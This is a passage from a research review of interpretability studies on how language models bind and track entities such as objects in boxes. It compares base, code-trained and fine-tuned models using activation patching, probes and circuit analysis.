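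To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues used CMAP, which patches activations between models instead of between prompts. Suppose Goat correctly answers "document" on an item where Llama-7B wrongly answers "computer". If Llama-7B switches to "document" when the outputs of its Value Fetchers are replaced with Goat's, then Goat's outputs contained something that Llama-7B's lacked.

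Prakash and colleagues patched each group in the Goat and FLoat circuits separately. They used every head in the Structure Readers, but only the heads that DCM had selected in the other groups. Patching the Value Fetchers raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and patching the Position Transmitters recovered much of the difference. They conclude that the fine-tuned models pass on better information about position and produce a better representation of the correct object.

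Goat's activations work in Llama-7B, which is strong evidence that the two models still encode a position in much the same way. Fine-tuning could have changed the directions or the scale of this encoding, and Goat's activations would then have been useless to Llama-7B.

The full recovery from patching the Value Fetchers doesn't show that Goat kept the original algorithm. These heads perform the last step of the lookup, so their outputs already contain the object Goat has chosen, and copying them is close to copying the answer. An entirely new algorithm in Goat's earlier layers would have given the same result if it delivered its answer through these heads. Also, at least 29 of the 56 Value Fetchers patched from Goat were not Value Fetchers in the original Llama-7B circuit.

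The Position Transmitters provide better evidence because they pass on a position, which Llama-7B's own Value Fetchers still have to use to find the object. Since accuracy rises, those Value Fetchers must have been able to do better than they did in the base model, where the position they received was too weak or too vague. This fits the earlier evidence that binding usually fails when the model selects the pair. The Position Transmitters' outputs don't recover the whole gain, so the rest must come from the Value Fetchers themselves or from information that reaches them another way.

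Another reason for caution is that CMAP doesn't show which weights training changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore proposes copying the weights themselves from one model to the other.

A successful patch also doesn't confirm a theory about what the activations contain. In an experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching a fine-tuned model's activations into a base model along the 16 directions where the two differed most recovered over 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. Patching along a particular mathematically defined plane raised the base model's score only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent.

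Hybrids of two models can also behave in ways that neither model does. In one comparison in *Represented but misread* (2026), inserting a fine-tuned model's activations moved the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model's own score was −0.04. A hybrid that matches the fine-tuned model's accuracy could therefore still work differently from it.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, replaced the keys and values that a base model had stored for earlier tokens with those of a fine-tuned version. They tested three models with up to 8 billion weights on twelve trained behaviours. Habits such as always answering in German usually transferred to the base model, but skills such as extracting records from text mostly didn't. This suggests that the improvements in those skills depend on the fine-tuned weights when the model produces its answer. The improvement on the box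 items may too, because the two groups of heads that helped Llama-7B both work at the final token. However, they didn't test binding, and they found that full fine-tuning and higher learning rates made the models depend less on the stored keys and values.

### Models whose abilities are known in advance

In late 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with much smaller models in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. It is hard to tell whether a large language model's ability is new, because we don't know everything the model could do before. To avoid this problem, Jain and colleagues controlled what their models could do. They created some with Tracr, a tool that converts a program directly into transformer weights, and trained others on strings generated from a formal grammar.

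In the main experiment, a model learned to count letters during pretraining. In one version, almost all the practice was on the letter "a" and only 0.1 per cent was on "b". Fine-tuning then trained the model to count "b" on strings that always contained one more "b" than "a". The model could therefore take a shortcut by counting "a" as before and adding one. It did well on strings where the shortcut worked and badly on others, so it seems to have learned the shortcut.

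Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition to an old ability a wrapper. Several results suggest that the old ability was still there:

- Removing between 5 and 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count the letter "a", when fine-tuning had used a small learning rate.
- A probe could still read the number of "a"s from the model's intermediate layers.
- When the researchers trained the model to count the letter "a" again, it needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had not learned to count that letter in pretraining. If "b" had been common in pretraining, it needed only 100 to 1,000 steps.

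Something similar happened in models that write short children's stories. Fine-tuning had reduced the share of stories with a plot twist to 12 per cent in two of the models. After 30 steps of retraining, the share rose to 56 per cent in one and 44 per cent in the other. In a comparison model that had never seen twists in pretraining, it rose from 12 to 31 per cent.

These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning tends to leave old abilities in place, but they don't settle what produced Goat's improvement, because an old ability can survive while new mechanisms produce the gain. Jain and colleagues also found that the outcome depends on the training. When "b" was common enough in pretraining, the model learned to count it during fine-tuning instead of using the shortcut. In the Tracr model, the attention pattern changed when the learning rate was higher and the data contained no shortcut.

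### Later comparisons

Prakash and colleagues studied one task in which nothing changes, one base model with 7 billion weights, and only that model's attention heads. They acknowledge that finding out whether their result is typical will take more tasks and models. Several later papers provide some evidence on this, but none repeats the comparison on box items with a newer base model.

The closest replication is *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, to work out which of two named people receives something. Unlike Goat, their model was trained on the test task itself. They searched for a new circuit after different amounts of training and measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. After three passes through the data, the circuit produced a gap of 11.5, and the heads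 added to the circuit accounted for 2.2 of it. After 100 passes, the gap was 26.7, and the added heads accounted for only 0.4.

Strengthening therefore explains much more of the improvement here than it does in Goat. At least one of the heads whose role grew had been a backup in the original model. Chhabra and colleagues also ran a narrower version of CMAP that transfers only where each head attends, not what it copies. The original heads performed better with the fine-tuned attention patterns, which is more specific evidence than copying their outputs provides. The heads that work against the right name also became stronger, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that fine-tuning mainly removes interference.

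GPT-2 small gets about 98 per cent of these items right without fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* argues that fine-tuning is therefore likely to strengthen the existing circuit, but could work differently on tasks where the base model does badly. The researchers fine-tuned three models, with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights, on five kinds of mathematical problem that the models initially did badly on. The circuits' components changed fairly little, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much.

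This is a reasonable objection to generalising from the box items, but it isn't evidence of a new algorithm. The researchers didn't test what information the changed connections carry, and a model could rewire an old procedure without replacing it. They also found circuits in the base models that reproduced most of those models' behaviour, but a circuit can do that by reproducing wrong answers, so this doesn't show that the base models could already solve the problems. Training a model directly on a task it fails at is more likely to produce something new than training Llama-7B on arithmetic, which happened to improve its score on boxes from 66 to 82 per cent.

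Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used the four groups from Llama-7B to help interpret circuits in newer Gemma and Llama 3 models, and found heads with related functions. That makes it less likely that the original circuit was peculiar to one model. But they studied only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show what the tuning changed.

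Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. They studied a different kind of binding, in which the model has to connect an item such as the Holi festival with the group it belongs to, using knowledge from pretraining rather than a list in the prompt. They found two or three important heads in each tuned model, and the same heads mattered in the base model. The effect they measured was about 9 to 80 times as large after tuning. Blocking the relevant attention in these heads reduced the effect by only 9 to 23 per cent, so most of it must depend on something else, and the increase doesn't show that tuning strengthened these heads.

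The test format can also exaggerate what tuning has changed. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. Tuned models seemed much more prone to this than base models in chat format. The increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had shown it when the test used plain text, which base models handle better. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without such hints was enough to produce the behaviour in chat format. The box items mostly avoid this problem because they are plain sentences for the model to complete.

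Gupta and colleagues also copied the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into the tuned model, a test missing from the research on boxes. The tuned model's behaviour barely changed. The heads were involved in the behaviour, but the changes to those weights didn't cause the difference between the models. Copying Llama-7B's weights for the 72 heads into Goat could show whether the old heads themselves improved or received better information from the rest of the model.

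## May 2024: which training data improve entity tracking

Goat and FLoat got better at finding objects in boxes after training on arithmetic. The idea that such training might help came from an earlier result involving program code. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) tested several models on a harder boxes task, in which the contents change. One of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models could track the changes to some extent, but GPT-3 could not. OpenAI had disclosed little about either model, but it had apparently trained GPT-3.5 on a lot of code and GPT-3 mainly on ordinary text.

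Each text in the task begins by describing seven numbered boxes that hold up to three objects each ("Box 0 contains the car, Box 1 contains the cross"). Up to twelve operations then put objects into boxes, remove them or move them between boxes. The model has to state what the boxes contain after these operations. Its answer for a box is correct only if it names every object in that box and no others.

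A single accuracy figure for this task would be misleading, because each operation affects at most two boxes and a model can get the others right by repeating the opening description. Kim and Schuster had found this problem in a 2021 experiment on beakers of coloured liquid, in which a probe recovered about 75 per cent of the beakers' states from a model's activations. In 88 per cent of cases, the beaker either still had its initial contents or was empty, and the probe was right on only 3 per cent of the rest.

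Kim and Schuster therefore reported accuracy separately for each number of operations on the box in question. They also compared the models with a baseline that randomly selects zero to three objects from the clauses mentioning that box. This baseline is much harder to beat than guessing among all the objects in the text.

GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. Only text-davinci-003, from the GPT-3.5 series, consistently beat the baseline when the contents had changed, and it was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations. OpenAI had also trained this model on human feedback, which could have explained the difference. But in a follow-up with six models, all three GPT-3.5 models did better than all three GPT-3 models, including one GPT-3.5 model that had been trained on code but not on human feedback. Training on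 code was therefore the most likely explanation, but this wasn't proven, because OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models or the details of their training.

A model can also learn the task through fine-tuning. Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5-base, a small model pretrained mainly on text, and it became nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. The same network trained from random weights mostly answered that the boxes were empty, so the fine-tuning must have built on something from pretraining. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell substantially when the test used different wording from the training examples.

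### Pairs of models with and without extra code

Open models allowed a better test because several developers had continued training a base model on code. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared five pairs of base and code-trained models in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*. They gave each model an instruction and two worked examples, and asked it to list the contents of all seven boxes.

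Smaller models often left boxes out or broke the format, so the researchers forced every answer into the pattern "Box 0 contains ..., Box 1 contains ...". This raised the overall accuracy of Llama 2 70B from 55 to 62 per cent. Its code-trained counterpart reached 70 per cent, so forcing the format helped this model about as much as training on code.

The table gives accuracy before and after code training. The right-hand column averages their results over all boxes with at least one operation.

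| Base model and code model | No operations on the box | At least one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B | 66% → 91% | 6% → 11% |
| Llama 2 13B, Code Llama 13B | 77% → 96% | 18% → 40% |
| Llama 2 70B, Code Llama 70B | 99% → 99% | 49% → 59% |
| DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 72% → 97% | 6% → 38% |
| Gemma 7B, CodeGemma 7B | 96% → 91% | 24% → 30% |
| Random baseline | 41% | 14% |

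Every code model did better than its base model on boxes with at least one operation. The gains were clear at 13 and 70 billion parameters. At 7 billion, they were small for Llama 2 and Gemma but very large for DeepSeek. Kim and colleagues suggest that model size and the amount of code both matter, since DeepSeek-Coder had 2 trillion tokens of further training and Code Llama had 500 billion.

The smaller Llama 2 models and DeepSeek also improved on boxes with no operations, so some of their gain may come from listing contents more reliably. The 70B pair is more informative because both models were already nearly perfect on those boxes. In that pair, code training added 5 points for boxes with one operation, 11 for two, 16 for three and 19 for four.

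The compounding of small improvements at each step probably isn't enough to explain the pattern. If each operation succeeded independently at the rate for one-operation boxes (72 per cent before code training and 77 per cent after), the gap after four operations would be about 8 points. The observed gap is larger, which suggests that code training improved state tracking itself, at least in this pair.

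### Mathematics and chat tuning

Mathematical data had no such consistent effect. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama 34B trained further on mathematics, scored 47.86 per cent on boxes with at least one operation, compared with 45.46 for Code Llama. DeepSeek-Math scored about three points higher than DeepSeek-Coder. Mistral 7B dropped from 28 to 20 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematical problems and solutions.

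Kim and colleagues also tested chat tuning, which uses SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback to make a model more useful in conversation. It improved entity tracking in every base model, especially the smaller ones. On boxes with at least one operation, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 6 to 25 per cent with 7 billion parameters, from 18 to 24 per cent with 13 billion, and from 49 to 53 per cent with 70 billion.

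The researchers describe the effect on code models as mixed. Only DeepSeek-Coder got worse on average over the same boxes, falling from 38 to 34 per cent, but the averages don't show how results differed between easy and hard items. Code Llama 13B improved from 61 to 71 per cent on boxes with one operation and fell from 25 to 23 per cent on boxes with three. Code Llama 70B with chat tuning had the highest average of all, at 65 per cent.

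After a single operation on a box, the base version of the smallest Llama 2 model was right 5 per cent of the time, the code version 14 per cent and the chat version 36 per cent. Chat tuning normally uses far less data than continued pretraining, so it is unlikely to have created state tracking from scratch. More likely, the base model had some ability that the prompt failed to bring out, and it repeated the box's initial contents instead. A near-zero score on this task is therefore poor evidence that a base model lacks the mechanism for tracking state.

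### Why FLoat improved on one test and not the other

The mathematics models compared included FLoat, whose arithmetic training had raised accuracy on Prakash and colleagues' static lookup task from 66 to 82 per cent. On Kim and colleagues' task, which includes operations, accuracy fell from 97.93 to 89.33 per cent for boxes with no operations and rose from 4.34 to 5.85 per cent for boxes with at least one. Kim and colleagues note that the numbers shouldn't match because the tasks differ, but we can't tell from this which difference matters.

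| | Prakash and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Word order in the list | object first, then box | box first, then objects |
| Box labels | random letters | numbers from 0 to 6, in order |
| Objects in each box | one, a single token long | up to three |
| Operations in the text | none | one to twelve |
| Prompt | the list and an unfinished sentence | an instruction and two worked examples first |
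| Answer | the next token | a list of all seven boxes |
| Correct if | the token is the right object | the box has all its objects and no others |

The small gain on boxes with at least one operation is not convincing evidence of better state tracking, because both scores are far below the random baseline of 14 per cent. Llama-7B was right only 0.7 per cent of the time after one operation, but 10.5 per cent after two. This is probably because a second operation can undo the first, so a model that always repeats the initial contents is sometimes right by accident.

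The boxes with no operations match the static task most closely, and the most important difference between the two is probably word order. In the task with operations, the description and the answer use the same wording and list the boxes in the same order. A model can therefore pass by copying the description from beginning to end, as one of the two worked examples does. Prakash and colleagues' word order prevents this copying, so their test measures whether a model can find an object from its box label.

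Arithmetic training could therefore have improved the lookup without affecting the copying. Llama-7B also had almost no room for improvement at 97.93 per cent. That limit explains the lack of a gain, but not the fall of almost nine points.

It could come from the operations, since even a box with no operations appears in a text where other boxes change, and FLoat may apply some of those changes to the wrong box. The strict scoring could then make a small weakness look larger. If a model copied each object correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get a box with two objects right only 90 per cent of the time.

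The prompt could also explain FLoat's loss, because fine-tuning on arithmetic instructions and answers may have made it worse at following the worked examples. Other models also lost accuracy on boxes with no operations after training on instructions. Mistral fell from 96 to 91 per cent after mathematical fine-tuning, and Llama 2 70B fell from 99 to 93 per cent after chat tuning. Code Llama's chat versions mostly didn't fall, so instruction training doesn't always lower accuracy, but the drops in Mistral and Llama 2 make FLoat's loss less surprising.

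The simplest way to find out would be to test Llama-7B and FLoat with both word orders, keeping the prompt, objects and scoring the same. Neither paper does this. The two results are compatible if arithmetic training improved binding on a static lookup but did little for state tracking. Tang and colleagues similarly treat the circuit research as work on binding and the code result as evidence about tracking changes. The finding that arithmetic training strengthened an existing circuit can therefore explain why code helps when the state changes only if the same heads are responsible for both.

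### The amount of data and the kind

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of training data could explain much of the difference between the code and mathematics results. Code Llama's further training used 500 billion tokens, while the mathematics problem set used to train Mistral was only 1.5 gigabytes. They put the gap at two orders of magnitude, but it is closer to three if a token is about four bytes. DeepSeek-Math was trained on a more comparable 120 billion tokens of mathematics, but it started from a model already trained on code.

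The training data also varied in format. FLoat and the fine-tuned Mistral learned from synthetic problems written as instructions, while DeepSeek-Math and Llemma learned from naturally occurring mathematical text. Only the latter two started from code models, so we can't separate the effect of format from that of earlier code training. All this makes the experiment weak evidence that training on mathematics doesn't help.

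Some of the improvement in the code models could come from longer training. Each has seen more data than its base model, and none of the five pairs includes a control model trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text. The larger gains on boxes with more operations make longer training less likely to be the whole explanation, but they don't rule it out.

Petty (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used a better-controlled design and pretrained models on different mixtures of code and ordinary language. In one condition, the total amount of data stayed the same, so more code meant less language. In the other, the amount of language stayed the same, so adding code increased the total. Only the first condition separates the effect of code from the effect of more data.

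Higher proportions of code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks that require structured output, such as converting sentences into formal representations of their meaning, but could harm performance on grammar, word structure and knowledge of the world. This is good evidence that code can improve performance outside programming and that the benefit depends on the task. Like the tasks that improved, following box operations has an exact procedure and a structured answer. But it also requires the model to understand English sentences, so we can't infer from these results how large the benefit for entity tracking should be.

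### Training on program execution

Kim and Schuster speculated that code helps because a programmer, or a model that writes programs, has to keep track of variables. Ordinary code gives the values of variables only indirectly. After `x = 3` and `x = x + 2`, for example, x is 5, but the 5 doesn't appear in the code. It does appear in an execution trace, which records the values of the variables as the program runs. If code helps because it involves tracking variables, training on traces should help even more.

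In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), fine-tuning on traces did greatly improve Llama 3.1 8B's predictions of a program's state after its next line. Before fine-tuning, the model got the control flow right 53.8 per cent of the time but the full state only 10.6 per cent. The trace format also had a large effect. When the trace gave smaller steps with their intermediate values, the model predicted variables correctly 80.4 per cent of the time without fine-tuning, though it mostly had to copy a value that was already there.

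This also makes the trained models harder to interpret. *Debugging code world models* (2026) points out that a trace with the full state after every operation turns one long tracking problem into many short updates. A model could become very good at these updates without being able to track any more changes when it answers directly. The paper also cites research in which training on traces had mixed benefits across model families, and traces were sometimes more useful as an aid at test time than as training data.

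*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) reports a more discouraging result for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The researchers had another model rewrite execution traces as step-by-step explanations in English, then used LoRA to fine-tune QwQ-32B on them. Fine-tuning did not overcome the model's failures on the paper's benchmark, which requires a model to follow an algorithm's state and also to reverse the algorithm. This is only weak evidence against using traces to train state tracking, because reversing an algorithm is harder than keeping track of its variables and LoRA restricts what the model can learn.

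All three papers concern programs. Better predictions of variables like x and y don't establish that a model will also track apples and boxes in prose better. Goat and FLoat are a reason not to assume that a gain on one tracking task carries over to another.

### Stories instead of boxes

Code might also look more important than it is because the boxes task resembles a program. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) replaced the boxes with short stories. In one, Lila puts a bookmark into a bag, moves it to a drawer and glances out of the window. The harder stories involve up to four objects and four places.

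The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to two continuations, instead of asking them to list anything. In one, Lila later takes the bookmark from the right place, and in the other she takes it from a wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The accuracy of Pythia models rose from 53.5 per cent with 70 million weights to 89.6 per cent with 12 billion. The model with 410 million had already reached the level of human participants, who chose correctly 79.3 per cent of the time, though they had only 40 seconds to read each story. Replacing the objects with invented words or unlikely objects, such as a volcano, changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so they weren't relying on where such objects usually belong.

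The stories are easier in an important way than the boxes, where the smallest open models with robust tracking had 7 billion weights and a great deal of code training. In the stories, the model has to say where an object is, and one sentence usually states its final place ("She moved the bookmark from the bag to the drawer"), so the model can often succeed by finding the last sentence about the object. To say what a box contains after three operations, it has to combine all three with the initial contents. The stories are therefore closer to binding, though a newer pair can replace an older one.

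Drożdż and Heilbron also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 on the stories. Tuning raised accuracy by up to 52.4 percentage points when the model had to answer a question in words. It didn't improve accuracy when the model had to choose between continuations, and the smallest model's accuracy on that task fell from 88.5 to 78.0 per cent. This supports the idea that some of the gains from chat tuning on the boxes came from the model getting better at expressing an ability that the base model already had.

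The stories can't show whether code is necessary, because the pretraining data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included some code. Drożdż and Heilbron call for controlled comparisons between models trained with and without code. If both did equally well on the stories but only the code-trained models could follow several operations on a box, code would be helping with state changes rather than binding.

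## 2025 and 2026: what models do when the state changes

The gain Kim and colleagues found from training on code was clearest for boxes whose contents change. Prakash and colleagues didn't test their circuit on such boxes. To judge whether code training strengthened that circuit, we first need to know how models handle changes.

A model could keep a running record of the boxes and update it after every operation, or it could wait for the question and then collect the information about the relevant box from the text. The running record would need mechanisms that a static lookup doesn't have, while collecting the information at the end could rely mostly on the binding circuit.

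### Gathering the contents at the question

Tang and colleagues looked for a running record in Code Llama 13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Their texts contain up to twelve operations and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Like Prakash and colleagues, they named each object before its box.

They trained two main sets of probes on the activations at the final "the". The global probes predicted which of the seven boxes held each object, if any. The local probes predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question. They scored both sets on objects mentioned in the text, because most of the 100 possible objects never appear and a probe could score well by always predicting "absent".

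In Code Llama 13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Other probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned. The final token therefore contains information about the objects in general, but that information is organised only for the box in question.

The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the local probes work, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes. The probes detected 63 per cent of the objects in the queried box, and 57 per cent of their positive answers were correct. Similar probes did much worse at the box labels inside the operations, where we might expect a model to update its record. They detected 29 per cent of the objects, and 13 per cent of their positive answers were correct.

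Tang and colleagues found no sign that the model works through the changes in order at the final token, one layer after another. If Box 1 starts with a peach and then receives a watch and an apple, working in order should make the state with only the peach readable in earlier layers than the later states. Instead, earlier states were readable in about the same layers as the final one, which suggests that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel.

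Linear probes can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so these results don't rule out a running record. The prompt also matters. Llama-3.1-70B named the exact contents of a box after one operation only 29 per cent of the time without worked examples, and 91 per cent with two. Code Llama 13B scored only 5 per cent without examples, partly because it rarely identified empty boxes correctly. Tang and colleagues ran the main experiments without examples, and some of their results suggest that adding examples may change the mechanism.

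### Putting an object into a box

Suppose the peach is in Box 1 and the text adds "Put the watch into Box 1". Tang and colleagues used path patching in Code Llama 13B to find the heads that help the model name the peach and those that help it name the watch. They found four groups of heads in each search and describe them as doing the same jobs as the four groups in Llama-7B.

The two circuits share a fair number of heads at the final token, where the model uses a position to fetch the object, but few of the heads that work at the box labels, including the counterparts of the Structure Readers. To test whether these different heads do different jobs, the researchers swapped one group at a time between the circuits. The counterparts of the Structure Readers were the most interchangeable, despite their small overlap. Different heads seem to perform the same kind of binding for the two types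 of sentence.

The circuits also encode positions in nearly the same way. Tang and colleagues identified the directions in the residual stream that carry the position of an object from the opening description. Patching only those directions worked just as well for objects that the text added later, and directions identified from the later objects also worked for the original ones. The team found similar shared directions in Gemma-2-2B.

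Adding an object is therefore much like binding one in the opening list, and training that improves how a model uses positions at the final token could improve both. But Code Llama 13B also struggles to give complete answers on these items. The first object it named was correct 91 per cent of the time, but its complete answer only 19 per cent. It usually named either the original contents or the added objects, rarely both. The model can retrieve each pair without reliably combining them, and a static test with one object per box can't reveal this weakness.

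### Removing an object

Removal is harder to study because the correct behaviour is not to name something. Tang and colleagues compared the model's raw score for an object with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0". Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the removed object's score much less, so the removed object fell in the ranking. The effect was weaker but still present when the question was about a different box. The model seems to suppress a removed object everywhere rather than only in the box it came from.

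The researchers then looked for a "remove tag", an internal mark that an object has been removed. Probes could read whether an object had been removed both at the object's name and, more accurately, at the box label in the removal sentence. When the researchers erased this information at the label, the model still left the object out. When they erased it at the object's name in an early layer, the model often named the object again, so the model was using the information at the name even though probes read it less accurately there.

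The location of the tag explains why the suppression is global. The word "apple" comes before "Box 0" in the sentence, so a tag at "apple" can't record which box the sentence names later. The original benchmark doesn't expose this shortcut because each object appears in only one box, so once an object has left that box, the model can suppress it everywhere without making an error.

The shortcut should fail when two boxes contain the same kind of object. In one test, Box 0 contains a pill and Box 3 contains a jar and a pill. The pill is removed from Box 0, and the model must then say what Box 3 contains. Code Llama 13B wrongly left out Box 3's pill in 56 per cent of these items, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27 per cent. Erasing the tag in the best single layer restored the pill to the answer in 73 and 74 per cent of these failures, respectively. This is strong evidence that the models use the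 tag, because the tag explanation predicted an error that the usual test had missed, and erasing the tag usually corrected it.

The larger model must also have another method. Another test describes a peach being removed from Box 1 and then put into Box 0, and the model has to say what is in Box 0. Code Llama 13B left out the peach 62 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 1 per cent, so the larger model can evidently let a later addition override an earlier removal. Erasing the tag fixed only 24 per cent of the smaller model's failures, probably because the model also has to work out which operation came last.

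Tang and colleagues describe a move as a removal plus an addition, in which the object gets a remove tag and the destination gets a new binding. This account fits the results of their interventions, but it doesn't fully explain why the model can still name the object in its new box when the tag should suppress it everywhere.

### Choosing between old and new values

Some changes replace a value without any instruction to remove the old one. A user might say they prefer gluten-free meals and later say they prefer Mediterranean ones. Both preferences remain in the text, so the model has to choose the current one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied this by repeatedly assigning new values to the same variable. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of the correct variable.

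In dialogues about preferences, a probe could usually still read the current value when the model answered with an old one. In these cases, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 85 per cent. After adjusting for text length, the share of the model's attention on old values rather than the current one was 19 percentage points higher when the model was wrong.

To test whether attention caused the errors, Guo and colleagues created matching texts in which the earlier assignments belonged to other variables, so they no longer competed with the current value. They then copied parts of the successful runs on these texts into the failed runs. Copying the keys at the old values recovered 49 per cent of the difference in scores, while copying the key at the current value made the result worse. The main problem was therefore that the keys at the old values matched the query too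 well.

Larger models tolerate more revisions, but GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion weights still made errors with 64 old values, even though they answered correctly on every text of the same length without revisions. These results support the earlier evidence that binding tends to fail when the model selects a pair. They also suggest one way training could improve state tracking without a new algorithm, by making old values match the query less well.

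### Following a swap

A swap is a better test of whether the model updates its record, because it changes the contents of two boxes at once without naming either object. Oh and Demberg used texts like this one: Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The items in R and S are swapped. Which item does Box R contain?

Suppose the three pairs have the binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, in the order of the list. A model with a running record would rewrite the pairs after the swap, so that R goes with the sock and S with the rabbit. Oh and Demberg propose that the model instead leaves the original pairs alone and changes the ID it looks for when it answers:

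new ID = 1 if the old ID is 0; 0 if the old ID is 1; otherwise the old ID

The question about Box R starts with ID 0. The rule changes this ID to 1, and the model retrieves the sock from its place in the original list. For a question about Box T, the ID stays 2, so the answer is still the toy.

Their patching experiments mostly support this account. Information about the object travels from its original mention to the final token without passing through an updated box label, while information about the boxes passes through the swap sentence. Patching the full stop after that sentence had only a limited effect, mainly on the answer about the box in question. If the model had stored the new contents of every box there, the patch should have affected the answers about all three. Results were similar with five boxes and an additional distractor swap.

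They then searched for the responsible heads in four instruction-tuned models and tested them with all other heads disabled.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit alone | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

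The comparison covers only the scores of the three objects in the text, so random heads do about as well as guessing. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 heads recover most of the ability, though other heads must account for the last eleven points or help these heads work better.

One group of heads at the final token seems to carry the changed ID. Oh and Demberg copied only these heads' attention patterns into the original text from another text, whose answer was the first object in its list. This raised the score of the rabbit, the first object in the original list, by 6.8. In a control, the other text differed only in its objects, and copying the attention patterns raised the score of that text's answer by just 0.3. The heads therefore determine which place in the list to use, much like the heads that carry positions in the static circuit.

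In Gemma-2-9B, changing the ID in the query redirected attention, and also making the same change to the keys mostly cancelled the effect, as we would expect if the head matches two copies of an ID. In the Llama models, changing the keys had a much larger effect than changing the query, and changing both didn't cancel the effect.

A single swap requires replacing an ID only once, so these experiments can't show how a model handles a sequence of swaps. Suppose the text then swaps the contents of S and T, which puts the rabbit in T. To answer a question about T, the model has to start with ID 2, apply the later swap to get 1, and then apply the earlier swap to get 0, the rabbit's ID. If it applied the swaps in the order of the text, it would end up with ID 1 and answer "sock". So a model that retrieves the object at the end still has to process dependent changes in the right order.

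*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that when Google's gemma-4-26b had to answer immediately, it tracked one swap perfectly, but its accuracy was 88 to 94 per cent after two swaps and 40 to 75 per cent after three or four. The model could still report the last swap correctly every time, so it had access to the text but failed to work out its consequences. The paper also reports that activations copied at a boundary in the text can carry the state of the objects. If so, this model keeps some kind of running state, and the results from Tang and colleagues and from Oh and Demberg may not hold for every model.

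### Models that learn to combine changes

Models can learn a very different method if training requires it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of up to 100 permutations, which are instructions for rearranging three or five objects. After each one, the model had to predict the resulting order of all the objects.

Many of the models seem to have learned what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring instructions into larger ones instead of following one object through the sequence. For example, swapping R with S and then S with T is equivalent to one rotation in which R gets what was in S, S gets what was in T, and T gets what was in R. A model can work this out without knowing what any of the boxes contain.

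Each layer can then combine the results of the previous one:

instructions 1 to 4 = (instruction 1, then 2), then (instruction 3, then 4)

The model computes both brackets in one layer and combines the results in the next. The number of instructions it can cover doubles with each layer, so seven layers are in principle enough for 100.

The evidence comes from patching and probes. When Li and colleagues restored the correct activations for a growing part of the sequence, the amount they had to restore increased roughly exponentially with each layer. In later layers, probes could also read the result of much longer sequences. The researchers caution that these patterns are necessary for the associative algorithm but don't prove that a model uses exactly that algorithm.

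Other models combined this method with a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Parity is easy to calculate over a whole sequence and rules out half of the possible final orders. These models computed parity in early layers and used something like the associative algorithm for the rest. They usually performed less well on long sequences.

Pretraining affected which method a model learned, but not consistently. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity shortcut if they started from random weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they were pretrained. First training the pretrained Pythia models to predict parity was enough to make them learn the shortcut instead.

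Earlier training can favour an algorithm without providing an early version of it. Li and colleagues trained models from random weights on artificial documents whose tokens followed a few topics, with no state to track, and these models always learned the associative algorithm in later training. Pythia's preference for an algorithm may, but need not, mean that pretraining had already created part of a mechanism for combining changes.

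Training on permutations is the clearest example of models learning a different algorithm from the binding circuit's lookup. Models that began with random weights also learned to combine permutations, so they can't have depended on an inherited circuit. The pretrained models are a less clear example because the researchers didn't compare their internal mechanisms before and after this training.

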